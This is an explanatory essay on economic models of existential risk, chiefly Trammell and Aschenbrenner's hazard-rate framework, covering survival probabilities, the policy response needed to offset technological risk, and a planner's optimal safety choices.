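# Policy Responses to Technological Progress and Existential Hazard Rates

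## Hazard rates, technology and policy: the background

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of how the risk of such a catastrophe changes as technology advances. In many of these models, technology raises the risk, for instance through nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, while policy lowers it. Policy responds to technology because technology makes societies richer and gives them more to lose. Whether the risk grows or shrinks in the long run depends on which effect is stronger.

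The central work, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, differs between versions. In the 2020 version, inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead let technology grow at a steady pace and ask how much consumption a society would sacrifice to stay safe. Another version followed in December 2025.

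Definitions of existential catastrophe also vary a little. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord included a world stuck for ever at the level of foragers or under a global tyranny, because either would destroy humanity's potential. His definition is somewhat broader than the total loss of welfare used in the economic models, so his probabilities and theirs do not refer to quite the same event.

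### Why a constant hazard is fatal in the end

The hazard rate, written δ, is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Let S(t) be the probability of surviving to time t. In each short interval the hazard removes a fraction of whatever survival probability remains, and adding up these losses gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral is the hazard rate added up from now until t. Over all future time, it gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Cumulative risk can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The chance of survival is about 37% when X is 1 and about 5% when X is 3.

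If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90%, but it falls to about 37% for 1,000 years and roughly 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 years. Cutting the hazard rate tenfold, to 0.01% a year, only postpones the end, since the chance of survival still drops to about 37% after 10,000 years.

Under a constant hazard rate, a long record of survival does not lower future risk either. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, illustrates constant hazards with radioactive decay, where an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted. A civilization facing a constant hazard of 0.1% a year has a half-life of about 693 years, however long it has already survived.

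Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that with a constant yearly risk, the probability of surviving for ever is exactly zero. Eubanks gives the example of someone who stores data on hard drives and adds one independent drive every year. The data then have a real chance of lasting for ever, but any constant chance of an event that destroys all the drives at once brings the probability back to zero.

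For humanity to have a good chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, the hazard rate has to keep falling. *What is existential security*, a summary of part of Ord's book *The Precipice*, gives his example. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity lasts another 100 centuries on average. If each century instead carries a tenth less risk than the one before (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is better than 90%.

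Even a hazard rate that falls towards zero is not enough for long-term survival if it falls too slowly. The table gives the probability of survival under three hazard rates that all start at 0.1% a year. The first is constant. The second falls roughly like 1/t, reaching half its starting value after 100 years and a third after 200. The last falls exponentially, by 1% a year.

| Years from now | Constant hazard | Hazard falling like 1/t | Hazard falling exponentially |
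|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 78.7% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 39.8% | 90.5% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 90.5% |

Cumulative risk under the 1/t hazard is infinite, although the hazard looks reassuring for a very long time. Its survival curve follows a power law, a pattern in which, according to *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024), the chances of survival improve with age. They improve too slowly to limit the cumulative risk, which grows without limit like the logarithm of time. Under the exponential fall, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.1. A hazard proportional to t^(−κ) has a finite total only if κ is greater than 1.

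All of this assumes an unlimited future. If the future has an end, a tiny constant hazard can be low enough to make surviving until then likely. *What is existential security* gives the example of a risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year. If that risk stays constant for a trillion years, until some insurmountable limit such as the death of the last stars, it adds up to only about 1%.

### Technology, policy and the price of safety

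The models represent the state of the world with a few numbers. The technology level, A, is measured as the most that society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. The policy variable, x, is the share of that maximum that people actually consume, so consumption is C = Ax, and a lower x means stricter policy. If A is 100 and x is 0.9, people consume 90 and give up 10 for safety.

In practice x covers two kinds of sacrifice. Bans and regulations on risky production deprive people of goods, and safety services such as pandemic detection use resources directly. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes some real restraints of the first kind. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the development and use of biological weapons. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms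 built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, which might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

Nobody has a good measure of how much the world sacrifices to reduce existential risk. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) think the true sacrifice is far larger, because that figure omits both the consumption people lose to regulation and the efforts against smaller disasters that also guard against the largest ones.

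The variable x reflects how much consumption society gives up for safety, and the models assume that this sacrifice lowers the hazard. In the real world, a pointless ban would lower consumption without lowering the hazard. A discovery that makes people safer without reducing consumption, such as a better vaccine, counts as technology, not as part of x.

### Elasticity, curvature and discounting

The technology elasticity, α, is the percentage rise in the hazard rate from a 1% rise in technology, with policy fixed. The policy elasticity, β, is the percentage fall in the hazard rate from a 1% cut in x, with technology fixed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 simulation, both are constant, with α equal to 1 and β equal to 2. If the hazard rate starts at 0.100% a year, a 1% rise in technology lifts it to 0.101%, and a 1% cut in x then lowers it to about 0.099%. The values of α and β are illustrative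 rather than estimated from data.

How much a society will give up also depends on how much it values its last bit of consumption. The usual assumption is a utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ), or log C when γ = 1

People with this utility function would give up the same percentage of their consumption to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, whether they are rich or poor. The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At consumption C, an extra unit is worth C^(−γ), so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit when γ is 1 and quarters it when γ is 2.

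Suppose γ is 1.5. Then consuming 4 units gives a utility of 1, consuming 100 gives 1.8, and no amount of consumption gives 2. Utility is zero at a consumption of 1, where life in the model is no better than death. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers utility by about 0.005 at 4 units but only 0.001 at 100, while the utility lost at death is nearly twice as large at 100. Wealth can therefore make it more worthwhile to give up consumption for safety, although the size of the effect depends heavily on γ.

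The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less future welfare counts than present welfare. At 2% a year, welfare 35 years ahead counts about half as much as welfare today, welfare a century ahead about 14% as much, and welfare 1,000 years ahead about two billionths as much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take 2% for ρ and 1.5 for γ as central estimates from macroeconomics.

The planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets policy to maximize expected discounted welfare. This is the sum of utility over all future dates, with each date weighted by the discount factor and by the probability S(t) that people still exist then. With a discount rate of 2%, the planner cares very little about anything beyond a few centuries, so any long-run safety that results is largely a by-product of protecting nearer generations.

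### State risk and transition risk

State risk accumulates for as long as a given level of technology exists. Nuclear arsenals, for example, create some chance of war every year they are kept ready for use. Transition risk comes from developing new technology and ends when development stops. In conference slides from January, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate.

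Time affects state risks and transition risks differently. Fifty years at a state risk of 0.1% a year add up to nearly a 5% chance of catastrophe, and leaving that state after twenty-five years roughly halves it. A transition risk, such as a single experiment with a 1% chance of disaster, is the same whether scientists run the experiment this year or next century. Fitch therefore describes state risks as dangers to meet as fast as possible, and transition risks as dangers to manage as sustainably as possible.

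A society often has to trade a temporary risk against a lasting one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* mentions biological capabilities that might permanently reduce the danger from biology but raise it briefly at first. Waiting to develop them allows more time for precautions but prolongs exposure to the original danger.

### Why the models concern human-made risk

Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened people long before there was much technology, but the risk of extinction from natural causes appears to be very small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the annual probability of natural extinction at likely below 1 in 870,000, based on the roughly 2 million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. If natural extinction occurs at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of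 1 in 870,000, the genus would have had only about a 10% chance of surviving this long, and at higher rates the chance would have been even smaller. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a weaker bound of 1 in 87,000 by the same standard, and 1 in 14,000 by a much stricter one.

Only a species that survived can look back on its record, so the record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this survivorship effect and found that in their simplest case it shifts the bounds by less than a factor of two. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and would see a short history behind them. This argument fails if science always takes a long and nearly fixed time to emerge, which the researchers consider implausible.

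Their bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so it excludes nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If we assume that one such war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in that year was more than four times even the 1-in-14,000 bound. Natural shocks may also do more damage to a fragile modern economy than they did to early humans, a caution that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report from the risk researcher Seth Baum.

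Estimates of human-made risk are much larger and much less certain than those of natural risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) fit their simulation to a present hazard of about 0.1% a year, an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. That is 870 times the natural bound. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century implies nearly twice Stern's rate, though ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it reasonable to see some guesswork in Ord's figure. Even if both estimates are ten times too high, human-made risk is still far larger than natural risk. The 2024 model therefore leaves natural catastrophe out of the hazard rate and defines "survival" as avoiding a human-made catastrophe until a natural one occurs.

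### The question and the rival answers

When technology advances, under what conditions does policy tighten enough to lower the hazard rate, and to lower it fast enough that cumulative risk stays finite?

One answer is that societies choose more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models by Aschenbrenner and the economist Charles Jones in which a richer society accepts slower growth for better odds of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025) also argue that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is typically above zero and may be high. People who think the danger comes from developing technology, as in Jones's model of research as Russian roulette, can reply that stopping before the riskiest discoveries is safer than hurrying through them. Others care more about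 which technologies advance than how fast, and would speed up vaccines while holding back the tools for engineering pathogens. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think actual policy falls far short of what even a conventional discount rate would justify, so they doubt that real governments resemble the planner at all.

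## How strong a policy response must be to cancel a technological boost

Before asking how far policy will tighten as technology advances, we can work out how far it would have to. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate depend on the technology level and the policy variable in this way:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ scales the hazard rate and equals it when A and x are both 1. In the 2024 simulation, δ̄ is 0.00012 a year. Technology starts at 2 in about 1949 and grows by 2% a year, reaching about 9 after 75 years. If people give up nothing for safety, the hazard rate is then 9 × 0.00012, or roughly 0.1% a year.

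The exponents are the technology elasticity, α, and the policy elasticity, β. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above 0, so better technology raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same. They think history supports this assumption. The share of consumption that people give up to prevent an existential catastrophe has only grown, because hardly anyone 300 years ago imagined that humanity might destroy itself. If the hazard rate has risen anyway, technology must have pushed it up.

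They also assume that β is above 1, which gives safety efforts diminishing returns. If β is 2 and technology stays fixed, cutting x from 1 to 0.9 removes 19% of the original hazard, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 3%. This assumption matters for finding the planner's best policy but not for the break-even calculation, which depends on how α and β compare.

β measures the effect of consuming a smaller share of what is possible, though it is easily misread as the effect of spending more on safety. If people give up 0.1% of their possible consumption, a 1% cut in x raises that to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. If they already give up 90%, the same cut raises it only to 90.1%. A high β is therefore more plausible when safety spending is tiny.

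### The break-even response

If technology A rises by a factor of m and x stays the same, the hazard rate rises by a factor of m^α, because (mA)^α = m^α · A^α. When α is 1, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate.

Now let policy respond, so that x falls by about η% for every 1% rise in technology. In symbols, x is proportional to A^(−η). When technology rises by a factor of m, x changes by a factor of m^(−η), and x^β by a factor of m^(−βη). Combining the two effects gives

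new hazard rate / old hazard rate = m^α · m^(−βη) = m^(α − βη)

The hazard rate falls only if the exponent is negative, which requires η to be greater than α/β. When η equals α/β, policy exactly cancels the technological boost. Consumption, Ax, changes by a factor of m^(1−η), so it rises if η is below 1.

The response elasticity η restates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's published function to make the break-even point easy to see, though η does not appear in their paper. The table below does the same, showing the effects of doubling technology when α is 1 and β is 2, the values used in their simulation.

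| Policy response | η | Effect on x | Effect on hazard rate | Effect on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Weak | 0.25 | ×0.84 | ×1.41 | ×1.68 |
| Break-even | 0.5 | ×0.71 | ×1 | ×1.41 |
| Strong | 0.75 | ×0.59 | ×0.71 | ×1.19 |
| Frozen consumption | 1 | ×0.5 | ×0.5 | ×1 |
| Shrinking consumption | 1.25 | ×0.42 | ×0.35 | ×0.84 |

Offsetting the added risk from better technology can require a very large increase in safety efforts. Suppose a society could consume 100 units but gives up 10 for safety and consumes 90. Technology then doubles, so it could consume 200. If the fraction it consumes, x, stays at 0.9, it gives up 20 units, twice as much as before, but its hazard rate still doubles. To keep the hazard rate unchanged, it must give up about 73 units, more than seven times the original amount. People are still better off, because they consume 127 units instead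 of 90.

The hazard rate must fall fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite. If technology grows at a steady rate g, the hazard rate falls at a rate of (βη − α)g. With 2% annual growth and η at 0.75, it falls by 1% a year, as in the earlier survival table. From a starting hazard rate of 0.1%, that gives about a 90% chance of surviving forever. The chance drops to 78% if η is 0.6 and to 8% if η is 0.51, so a response just beyond break-even makes long-term survival possible but unlikely.

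When technology grows more slowly, policy must respond more strongly to keep cumulative risk finite. If technology grows only as a power of time, t^k, the hazard rate falls like t^(−(βη−α)k), and cumulative risk is finite only if (βη − α)k is greater than 1. With η at 0.75 and the same elasticities as before, k must be above 2, so technology must grow faster than the square of time.

### Why β has to exceed α

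For the hazard rate to fall while consumption rises, η has to lie between α/β and 1. There is room between those two numbers only if β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) reach the same condition by writing x as C/A, which turns the hazard function into

δ = δ̄ · A^(α−β) · C^β

If consumption C stays fixed, better technology lowers the hazard rate only when β is greater than α. This condition means that a society becomes safer when it puts all its new productive capacity into safety.

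The more β exceeds α, the more of the gain from technology people can keep. If α is 1 and a society holds its hazard rate steady, each doubling of technology raises consumption by only about 7% when β is 1.1, but by 87% when β is 10.

If β equals α, freezing consumption only keeps the hazard rate constant. If β is below α, the hazard rate rises even when consumption is frozen. For example, if α is 2.5 and β is 2, it rises by 41% each time technology doubles. To hold it steady, people have to consume 16% less after every doubling. At 2% growth a year, ten doublings take about 350 years. By then, society could produce a thousand times as much as at the start but would consume less than a fifth as much. Because the hazard rate would only be constant, an existential catastrophe would still eventually occur.

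Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that when β is at or below α, an existential catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization. In that case, the speed of growth makes no difference to whether civilization survives. In the 2020 version, which uses a different hazard function, Aschenbrenner similarly warns that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and research has steeply diminishing returns.

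Whether β exceeds α depends largely on whether a society can decline to use what it invents. If it can ignore a new technology completely, it can keep its old way of life and its old hazard rate, so β is at least as high as α. β exceeds α if the society can use some of the new capacity for extra protection. But some inventions are dangerous even if nearly everyone refuses them. Once the method for making a pathogen more contagious is public, a ban on its use does not make the world as safe as it was before. If most future dangers are like that, β could well be below α.

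### What a single technology index leaves out

The hazard function treats technology as one number, although some inventions create danger and others reduce it. Research on pollution shows how much this simplification can matter. Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) models pollution with a damage function that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe as closely analogous to theirs. Brock and Taylor point out in *Economic Growth and the Environment* (2004) that the share of potential output going into pollution control in Stokey's model eventually approaches 100%. Likewise, if η is constant and above zero, the share given up for safety eventually approaches 100%. With 2% growth and an η of 0.75, after one century people consume only 22% of what they could, and after two centuries 5%.

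Real pollution control has been far cheaper. Brock and Taylor report that it costs no more than 1–2% of GDP in the United States by most measures, yet emissions of regulated pollutants fell. They infer that pollution-control technology must have improved. In their models, progress in producing goods raises emissions, while progress in pollution control lowers them.

In Brock and Taylor's *The Green Solow model*, the pollution version of the break-even condition is that emissions per unit of output must fall faster than output grows. Without better methods of pollution control, this requires ever larger investments. Yet over much of the period they studied, pollution control costs stayed small as a share of GDP and showed little upward trend.

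If existential safety works the same way, the hazard rate could fall without x falling much. Better vaccines and better detection of new diseases would reduce α instead, and could make it negative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for a negative technology elasticity in the generalized model in their 2024 appendix. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they list technological solutions as one way growth lowers risk, and rich societies' greater willingness to pay for safety as another. The basic function with a positive α captures only the greater willingness to pay.

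Some protective measures may also improve with time, regardless of technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an example in which the hazard rate is A times x, where x falls as policies and tools improve, on the fixed schedule (1+t)^(−2). If technology grows like (1+t)^0.5, x falls by 4% for each 1% rise in technology, and cumulative risk is finite. If technology grows like (1+t)^1.5, x falls by only 1.3% for each 1% rise, and the hazard rate declines too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. In this case η depends on the pace of technology, so it is not a fixed feature of how a society responds.

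Safety can also accumulate, but the variable x does not capture this. In the constant-elasticity function, a society that stops making sacrifices immediately loses all the protection those sacrifices provided. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead models the safety of advanced AI as a stock of knowledge. Research done today lowers the danger from every later AI model, and a fixed addition to the stock halves the hazard.

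In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced AI model would, without protection, create a hazard about 57 times the permitted ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times, which takes at least 17 months even if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. Breaking even is therefore mostly a matter of time, because knowledge has to build up before the dangerous model arrives. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so the 17-month figure depends on a productivity estimate fitted to forecasters' judgments.

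### What constant elasticities assume

With constant elasticities, the break-even response is the same at every level of technology, but there is no strong reason to expect the elasticities to be constant. If α and β vary, a small increase in technology still lowers the hazard rate when η exceeds the current ratio of α to β. A society's response can then be strong enough to lower the hazard rate at one level of technology but too weak at another.

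In one alternative hazard function from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 appendix, the first sacrifices for safety are especially effective. With their illustrative values, giving up the first 1% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by about 7%, compared with 2% under the basic function. The two functions have practically the same elasticities when x is close to zero. The basic function may therefore greatly understate how much a careless society's first efforts could lower the hazard rate, even if it is right about the distant future.

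Another of their alternatives starts from redundant safeguards. Every unit of consumption carries some risk, and each safeguard independently has a chance of preventing the disaster. The hazard function becomes

δ = A · x · e^(−b(1−x)/x)

where b measures how effective the safeguards are. The technology elasticity is 1, but the policy elasticity is 1 + b/x, which rises as x falls. If b is 1, the policy elasticity is 2 when people give up nothing and 11 when they consume only a tenth of what they could. To cancel a doubling of technology, the first society has to cut x by 27% and the second by only 6%. Staying safe gets easier as society becomes more cautious, because each additional layer of safeguards multiplies the protection from the others.

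But β could also fall as policy tightens. Suppose policy cannot affect a tenth of the original hazard, perhaps because it comes from secret laboratories that ignore every rule. With α at 1, let the hazard rate be proportional to A(0.1 + 0.9x²). The policy elasticity starts at 1.8, much like the case in the table. As x falls, the part that policy cannot affect makes up a growing share of the remaining hazard. Once people consume less than a third of what they could, the policy elasticity drops below 1, and putting all new capacity into safety no longer lowers the hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule this out, even in their generalized model, by assuming that the hazard rate goes to zero as consumption does. Their optimism about the long run therefore depends on there being no hazard that policy cannot affect, or on later technology providing a way to reduce it.

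## The view that richer societies will choose enough safety

How far policy tightens depends on how much consumption people are willing to give up for safety. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what a planner who weighs consumption against survival would choose. Under their central assumptions, the planner eventually tightens policy by more than the break-even amount, so the hazard rate falls as technology advances.

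They call safety a luxury, which in economics means a good that takes up a growing share of people's budgets as they get richer. In their model, this effect can make long-term survival possible even if technology never becomes harmless in itself and the planner cares little about the distant future.

### The planner's problem

The planner chooses how x changes over time in order to maximize expected discounted welfare:

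∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · S(t) · u(C(t)) dt

A higher x raises consumption, but it also raises the hazard rate, which lowers the probability of survival at every later date. Technology grows at a steady rate g whatever the planner does.

A catastrophe at time t would destroy all the expected welfare from then on. This is the value of civilization, v:

v(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s−t)) · (S(s)/S(t)) · u(C(s)) ds

Suppose the planner considers cutting x by 1% for a short time. People lose 1% of their consumption, and each unit of consumption at the margin is worth C^(−γ), so the loss of utility is 1% of C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard rate falls by β%. Since a catastrophe would cost v, the gain is 1% of βδv. The planner keeps cutting x until the loss and the gain are equal:

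C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write this first-order condition as A^(1−γ) · x^(−γ) = δ̄ · β · A^α · x^(β−1) · v. Multiplying both sides by x gives the shorter form.

The shorter form also tells us how much danger the planner will tolerate:

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv)

The ratio v/C^(1−γ) is the value of civilization measured in years of current consumption. If that value is 500 years and β is 2, the planner tolerates a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. If the value rises to 1,000 years, the tolerated rate falls to 1 in 2,000.

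### When the planner starts to act

As long as the hazard rate is below the level the planner tolerates, x stays at its maximum of 1 and society gives up nothing for safety. This is the case while

A^(−(α+γ−1)) ≥ δ̄ · β · v

Better technology lowers the left side. If β > α, a society that starts with better technology can consume more at the same hazard rate, so the right side rises over time. The two sides become equal at some date t*, and the planner cuts x from then on.

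In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, for example, giving up 1% of consumption in year 75, which stands for the present, would lower utility by about 0.0033 units a year and bring a benefit of only about 0.0015. The future is then worth about 210 years of consumption, so with β at 2 the planner tolerates a hazard rate of about 0.24% a year, while the actual rate is only 0.11%. By about year 100, the tolerated rate has fallen to 0.18% and the actual rate has risen to match it.

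Until then, policy does not offset technology's effect on the hazard rate. The response elasticity η is zero, and the hazard rate grows at α times the growth rate of technology, or 2% a year in the simulation. A 10% boost to technology raises the hazard rate by 10%. A boost that carries society past the threshold provokes some response. If technology briefly doubled in year 75, the planner would give up about 9% of possible consumption, and the hazard rate would rise by about 65% instead of 100%.

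The result is an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate rises and then falls as technology advances. It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that income inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. In this model, even a careful planner lets the hazard rate rise while society is poor, so a rising rate does not prove that policy is bad.

### How strongly the planner responds

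After t*, we can find the planner's choice by putting C = Ax and the hazard function into the first-order condition and solving for x:

x = (δ̄ · β · A^(α+γ−1) · v)^(−1/(β+γ−1))

If v stays fixed, a 1% rise in technology therefore lowers x by about η%, where

η = (α + γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

To lower the hazard rate, η must exceed the break-even value, α/β. Cross-multiplying gives β(α + γ − 1) > α(β + γ − 1), which simplifies to

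(β − α)(γ − 1) > 0

The model assumes that β is greater than α, so the planner's response is stronger than break-even exactly when γ is greater than 1. When technology rises by a factor of m, the hazard rate changes by a factor of

m^(α−βη) = m^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1))

When α = 1 and β = 2, the break-even value of η is 0.5. The table shows what a brief doubling of technology does after t* for different values of γ.

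| γ | η | Effect on x | Effect on hazard rate | Effect on consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | ×0.79 | ×1.26 | ×1.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | ×0.71 | ×1 | ×1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | ×0.66 | ×0.87 | ×1.32 |
| 2 | 0.67 | ×0.63 | ×0.79 | ×1.26 |
| 3 | 0.75 | ×0.59 | ×0.71 | ×1.19 |

In the central case, where γ is 1.5, a society that becomes able to produce twice as much chooses to consume only 32% more, and its hazard rate falls by 13%. If γ is 2, it consumes 26% more and the hazard rate falls by 21%. The planner always lets people consume some of the gain, because η stays below 1 however high γ is.

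The parameter γ determines whether wealth makes it easier to give up a given percentage of consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers utility by 1% of C^(1−γ). When γ is 1, that loss is the same for rich and poor. When γ is 1.5, people with four times as much consumption lose half as much utility. When γ is 0.5, they lose twice as much, and the planner becomes more reluctant to give up the same percentage unless v also rises.

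### Brief boosts and lasting growth

The table assumes a boost so brief that the value of civilization does not change. Lasting growth makes the future more valuable, which gives the planner another reason to tighten policy. Writing g_v for the growth rate of v, the hazard rate after t* falls at the rate

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) · g + β/(β + γ − 1) · g_v

Just after the peak in the simulation, the first term is 0.4% a year and the second is about 0.1%. A permanent doubling of technology at that point would lower the hazard rate by about 16%, compared with 13% for a brief doubling.

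Expected growth has a similar effect. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the cost of a sacrifice depends only on current technology, while its benefit depends on the value of the whole future. Of two societies with the same technology today, the one that expects faster growth will choose a lower x, provided it has reached the point where sacrifices are worthwhile.

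This extra motive fades over time when γ is above 1. Utility then never exceeds 1/(γ − 1), so the value of civilization, v, never exceeds 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). In the simulation this limit is 100, and v has already reached about 73 when the hazard rate peaks. Later improvements in safety come mostly from the fact that giving up consumption reduces utility less as society gets richer.

Greater concern for the future does much more for safety than an equal proportional increase in wealth, at least under the central value of γ. Late in the simulation, halving the planner's discount rate to 1% would multiply the hazard rate by about 0.57, while doubling technology multiplies it by only 0.87. With α at 1 and β at 2, the two changes would have equal effects only if γ were 3.

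### Why survival requires γ above 1

In the long run, the outcome depends on how the value of civilization compares with the welfare people give up to protect it. When γ is above 1, the value of civilization levels off, while the welfare lost by giving up a given percentage of consumption keeps falling. The hazard rate then falls exponentially, at (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1) times the growth rate of technology. With the simulation's parameters, x eventually falls by 1.2% a year, consumption grows by 0.8% and the hazard rate falls by 0.4%. Cumulative risk is finite, so civilization has a chance of surviving forever.

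When γ is exactly 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, so giving up 1% of consumption always lowers utility by the same amount, but utility has no upper limit. Because consumption grows exponentially, the value of civilization grows linearly. The hazard rate approaches ρ/((β − α)gt), which is 1/t with these parameters. It is 0.1% a year after 1,000 years and 0.01% after 10,000. As the earlier survival table showed, a hazard rate that declines this slowly makes catastrophe certain eventually.

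When γ is below 1, the cost of a percentage sacrifice rises with wealth, and the value of civilization rises just as fast. The two increases cancel, so the planner keeps the hazard rate constant in the long run:

δ* = (ρ − (β − α)(1 − γ)g/β) · (1 − γ)/(β + γ − 1)

If γ is 0.5 and the other parameters stay the same, δ* is 0.5% a year, which gives a civilization a half-life of about 140 years, however rich it becomes. In the table, this civilization's response to a brief boost was weaker than break-even. Lasting growth raises v just enough to bring the response up to break-even.

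Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that survival over an unlimited future is possible on the planner's path if and only if γ is greater than 1. But a γ only slightly above 1 gives little protection for a very long time. The hazard rate eventually halves about every 170 years when γ is 1.5, but only every 730 years when γ is 1.1. Moving γ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore makes it possible for civilization to survive forever while hardly changing the danger over the next few centuries.

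### The simulated path

The simulation uses the parameter values already given, with γ at 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the starting level of technology so that a year of life in year 75 is worth about four times annual consumption. For comparison, the economist Peter Klenow and colleagues put that ratio at roughly 5 for the United States in 2019.

The hazard rate starts at 0.024% a year in 1949 and peaks at about 0.18% near year 100. It then declines slowly and is still about 0.045% in year 400. The probability of surviving forever, counted from year 75, is about 65%.

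Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α, β and δ̄ partly so that the hazard rate would begin to fall around year 100, which corresponds to 2049. They also wanted the rise and fall to be easy to see on a graph. The simulation shows that a planner with ordinary preferences can produce such a curve, but it is not evidence that the real hazard rate will peak in the middle of this century.

Only about 8% of the cumulative risk after year 75 comes before the peak, because the hazard rate declines so slowly afterward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that with such curves, extinction can occur at random as long as the hazard rate is above zero. It also warns that a lack of coordination could keep societies from making the necessary effort.

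By year 400 on this path, the planner lets people consume only about 2.5% of what they could. They are still about 17 times as rich as in year 75 because technology has advanced. Anyone who finds it hard to imagine a society giving up more than 97% of its possible consumption has a reason to doubt the simulation, or at least its assumption of constant elasticities.

Even this cautious planner does not make civilization as safe as possible. In year 75, giving up 1% of consumption would lower the hazard rate by 2%, but the planner chooses not to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their model with earlier work on sustainable growth, which found conditions under which the path with the highest expected welfare is also the safest. In their model the two paths never quite coincide, because the planner gives up some chance of survival for consumption at every date, though less as society gets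 richer.

### Do the results depend on the hazard function?

In the basic model, the hazard rate rises only while society makes no sacrifices for safety, and it falls as soon as the sacrifices begin. That fits badly with the last century, when the two seem to have risen together.

To deal with this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the basic hazard function by

(1 − (1 − x)^ε) / x

with ε between 0.5 and 1. This is the function mentioned earlier in which the first sacrifices are especially effective, so the planner makes some as soon as civilization is worth preserving. In their example, with ε at 0.6, x declines smoothly from the start while the hazard rate rises to a rounded peak and then falls. By year 75 the planner is already giving up between 1% and 1.5% of consumption. The long-run growth rates are the same as before, and survival still requires γ to be above 1.

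The early part of the curve is much less robust than the late part. If the first sacrifices are too effective, x can fall rapidly from the start. With other functions of this kind, the hazard rate declines without first rising. The assumed shape of the hazard function near x = 1 determines whether there is a hump and when it peaks.

With the redundant safeguards described earlier, the threshold at γ = 1 remains, but the hazard rate eventually falls faster than in the basic model. It falls at g(γ − 1), which is 1% a year with the simulation's values of g and γ, instead of 0.4%. The sacrifices also grow far more slowly. Between the years 1,000 and 2,000, x falls by about half, whereas in the basic model it shrinks by a factor of more than 100,000. The planner uses the more effective safeguards partly to reduce risk faster and partly to let people consume more.

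In the most general version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner keep γ above 1 but drop the specific formula for the hazard rate. They assume that the hazard rate goes to zero as x does, that safety efforts do not have increasing returns, and that a 1% change in x affects the hazard rate at least as much as a 1% change in technology. Under these assumptions, consumption may or may not keep growing.

To find out which, imagine that consumption stays fixed at some level C while technology keeps advancing, so that all new capacity goes into safety. The ratio of the value of a little more safety to the value of a little more consumption then approaches

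R(C) = lim (A→∞) of (∂δ/∂x) · (C^γ/A) · 1/(ρ(γ − 1))

where the derivative is taken at x = C/A. If R(C) approaches a limit of 1 or less as C becomes very large, the planner lets consumption grow without bound. If the limit is above 1, safety remains the better use of extra capacity, and consumption does not grow forever. In the basic model R(C) is zero at every level of consumption, because putting all new capacity into safety eventually removes practically all of the hazard.

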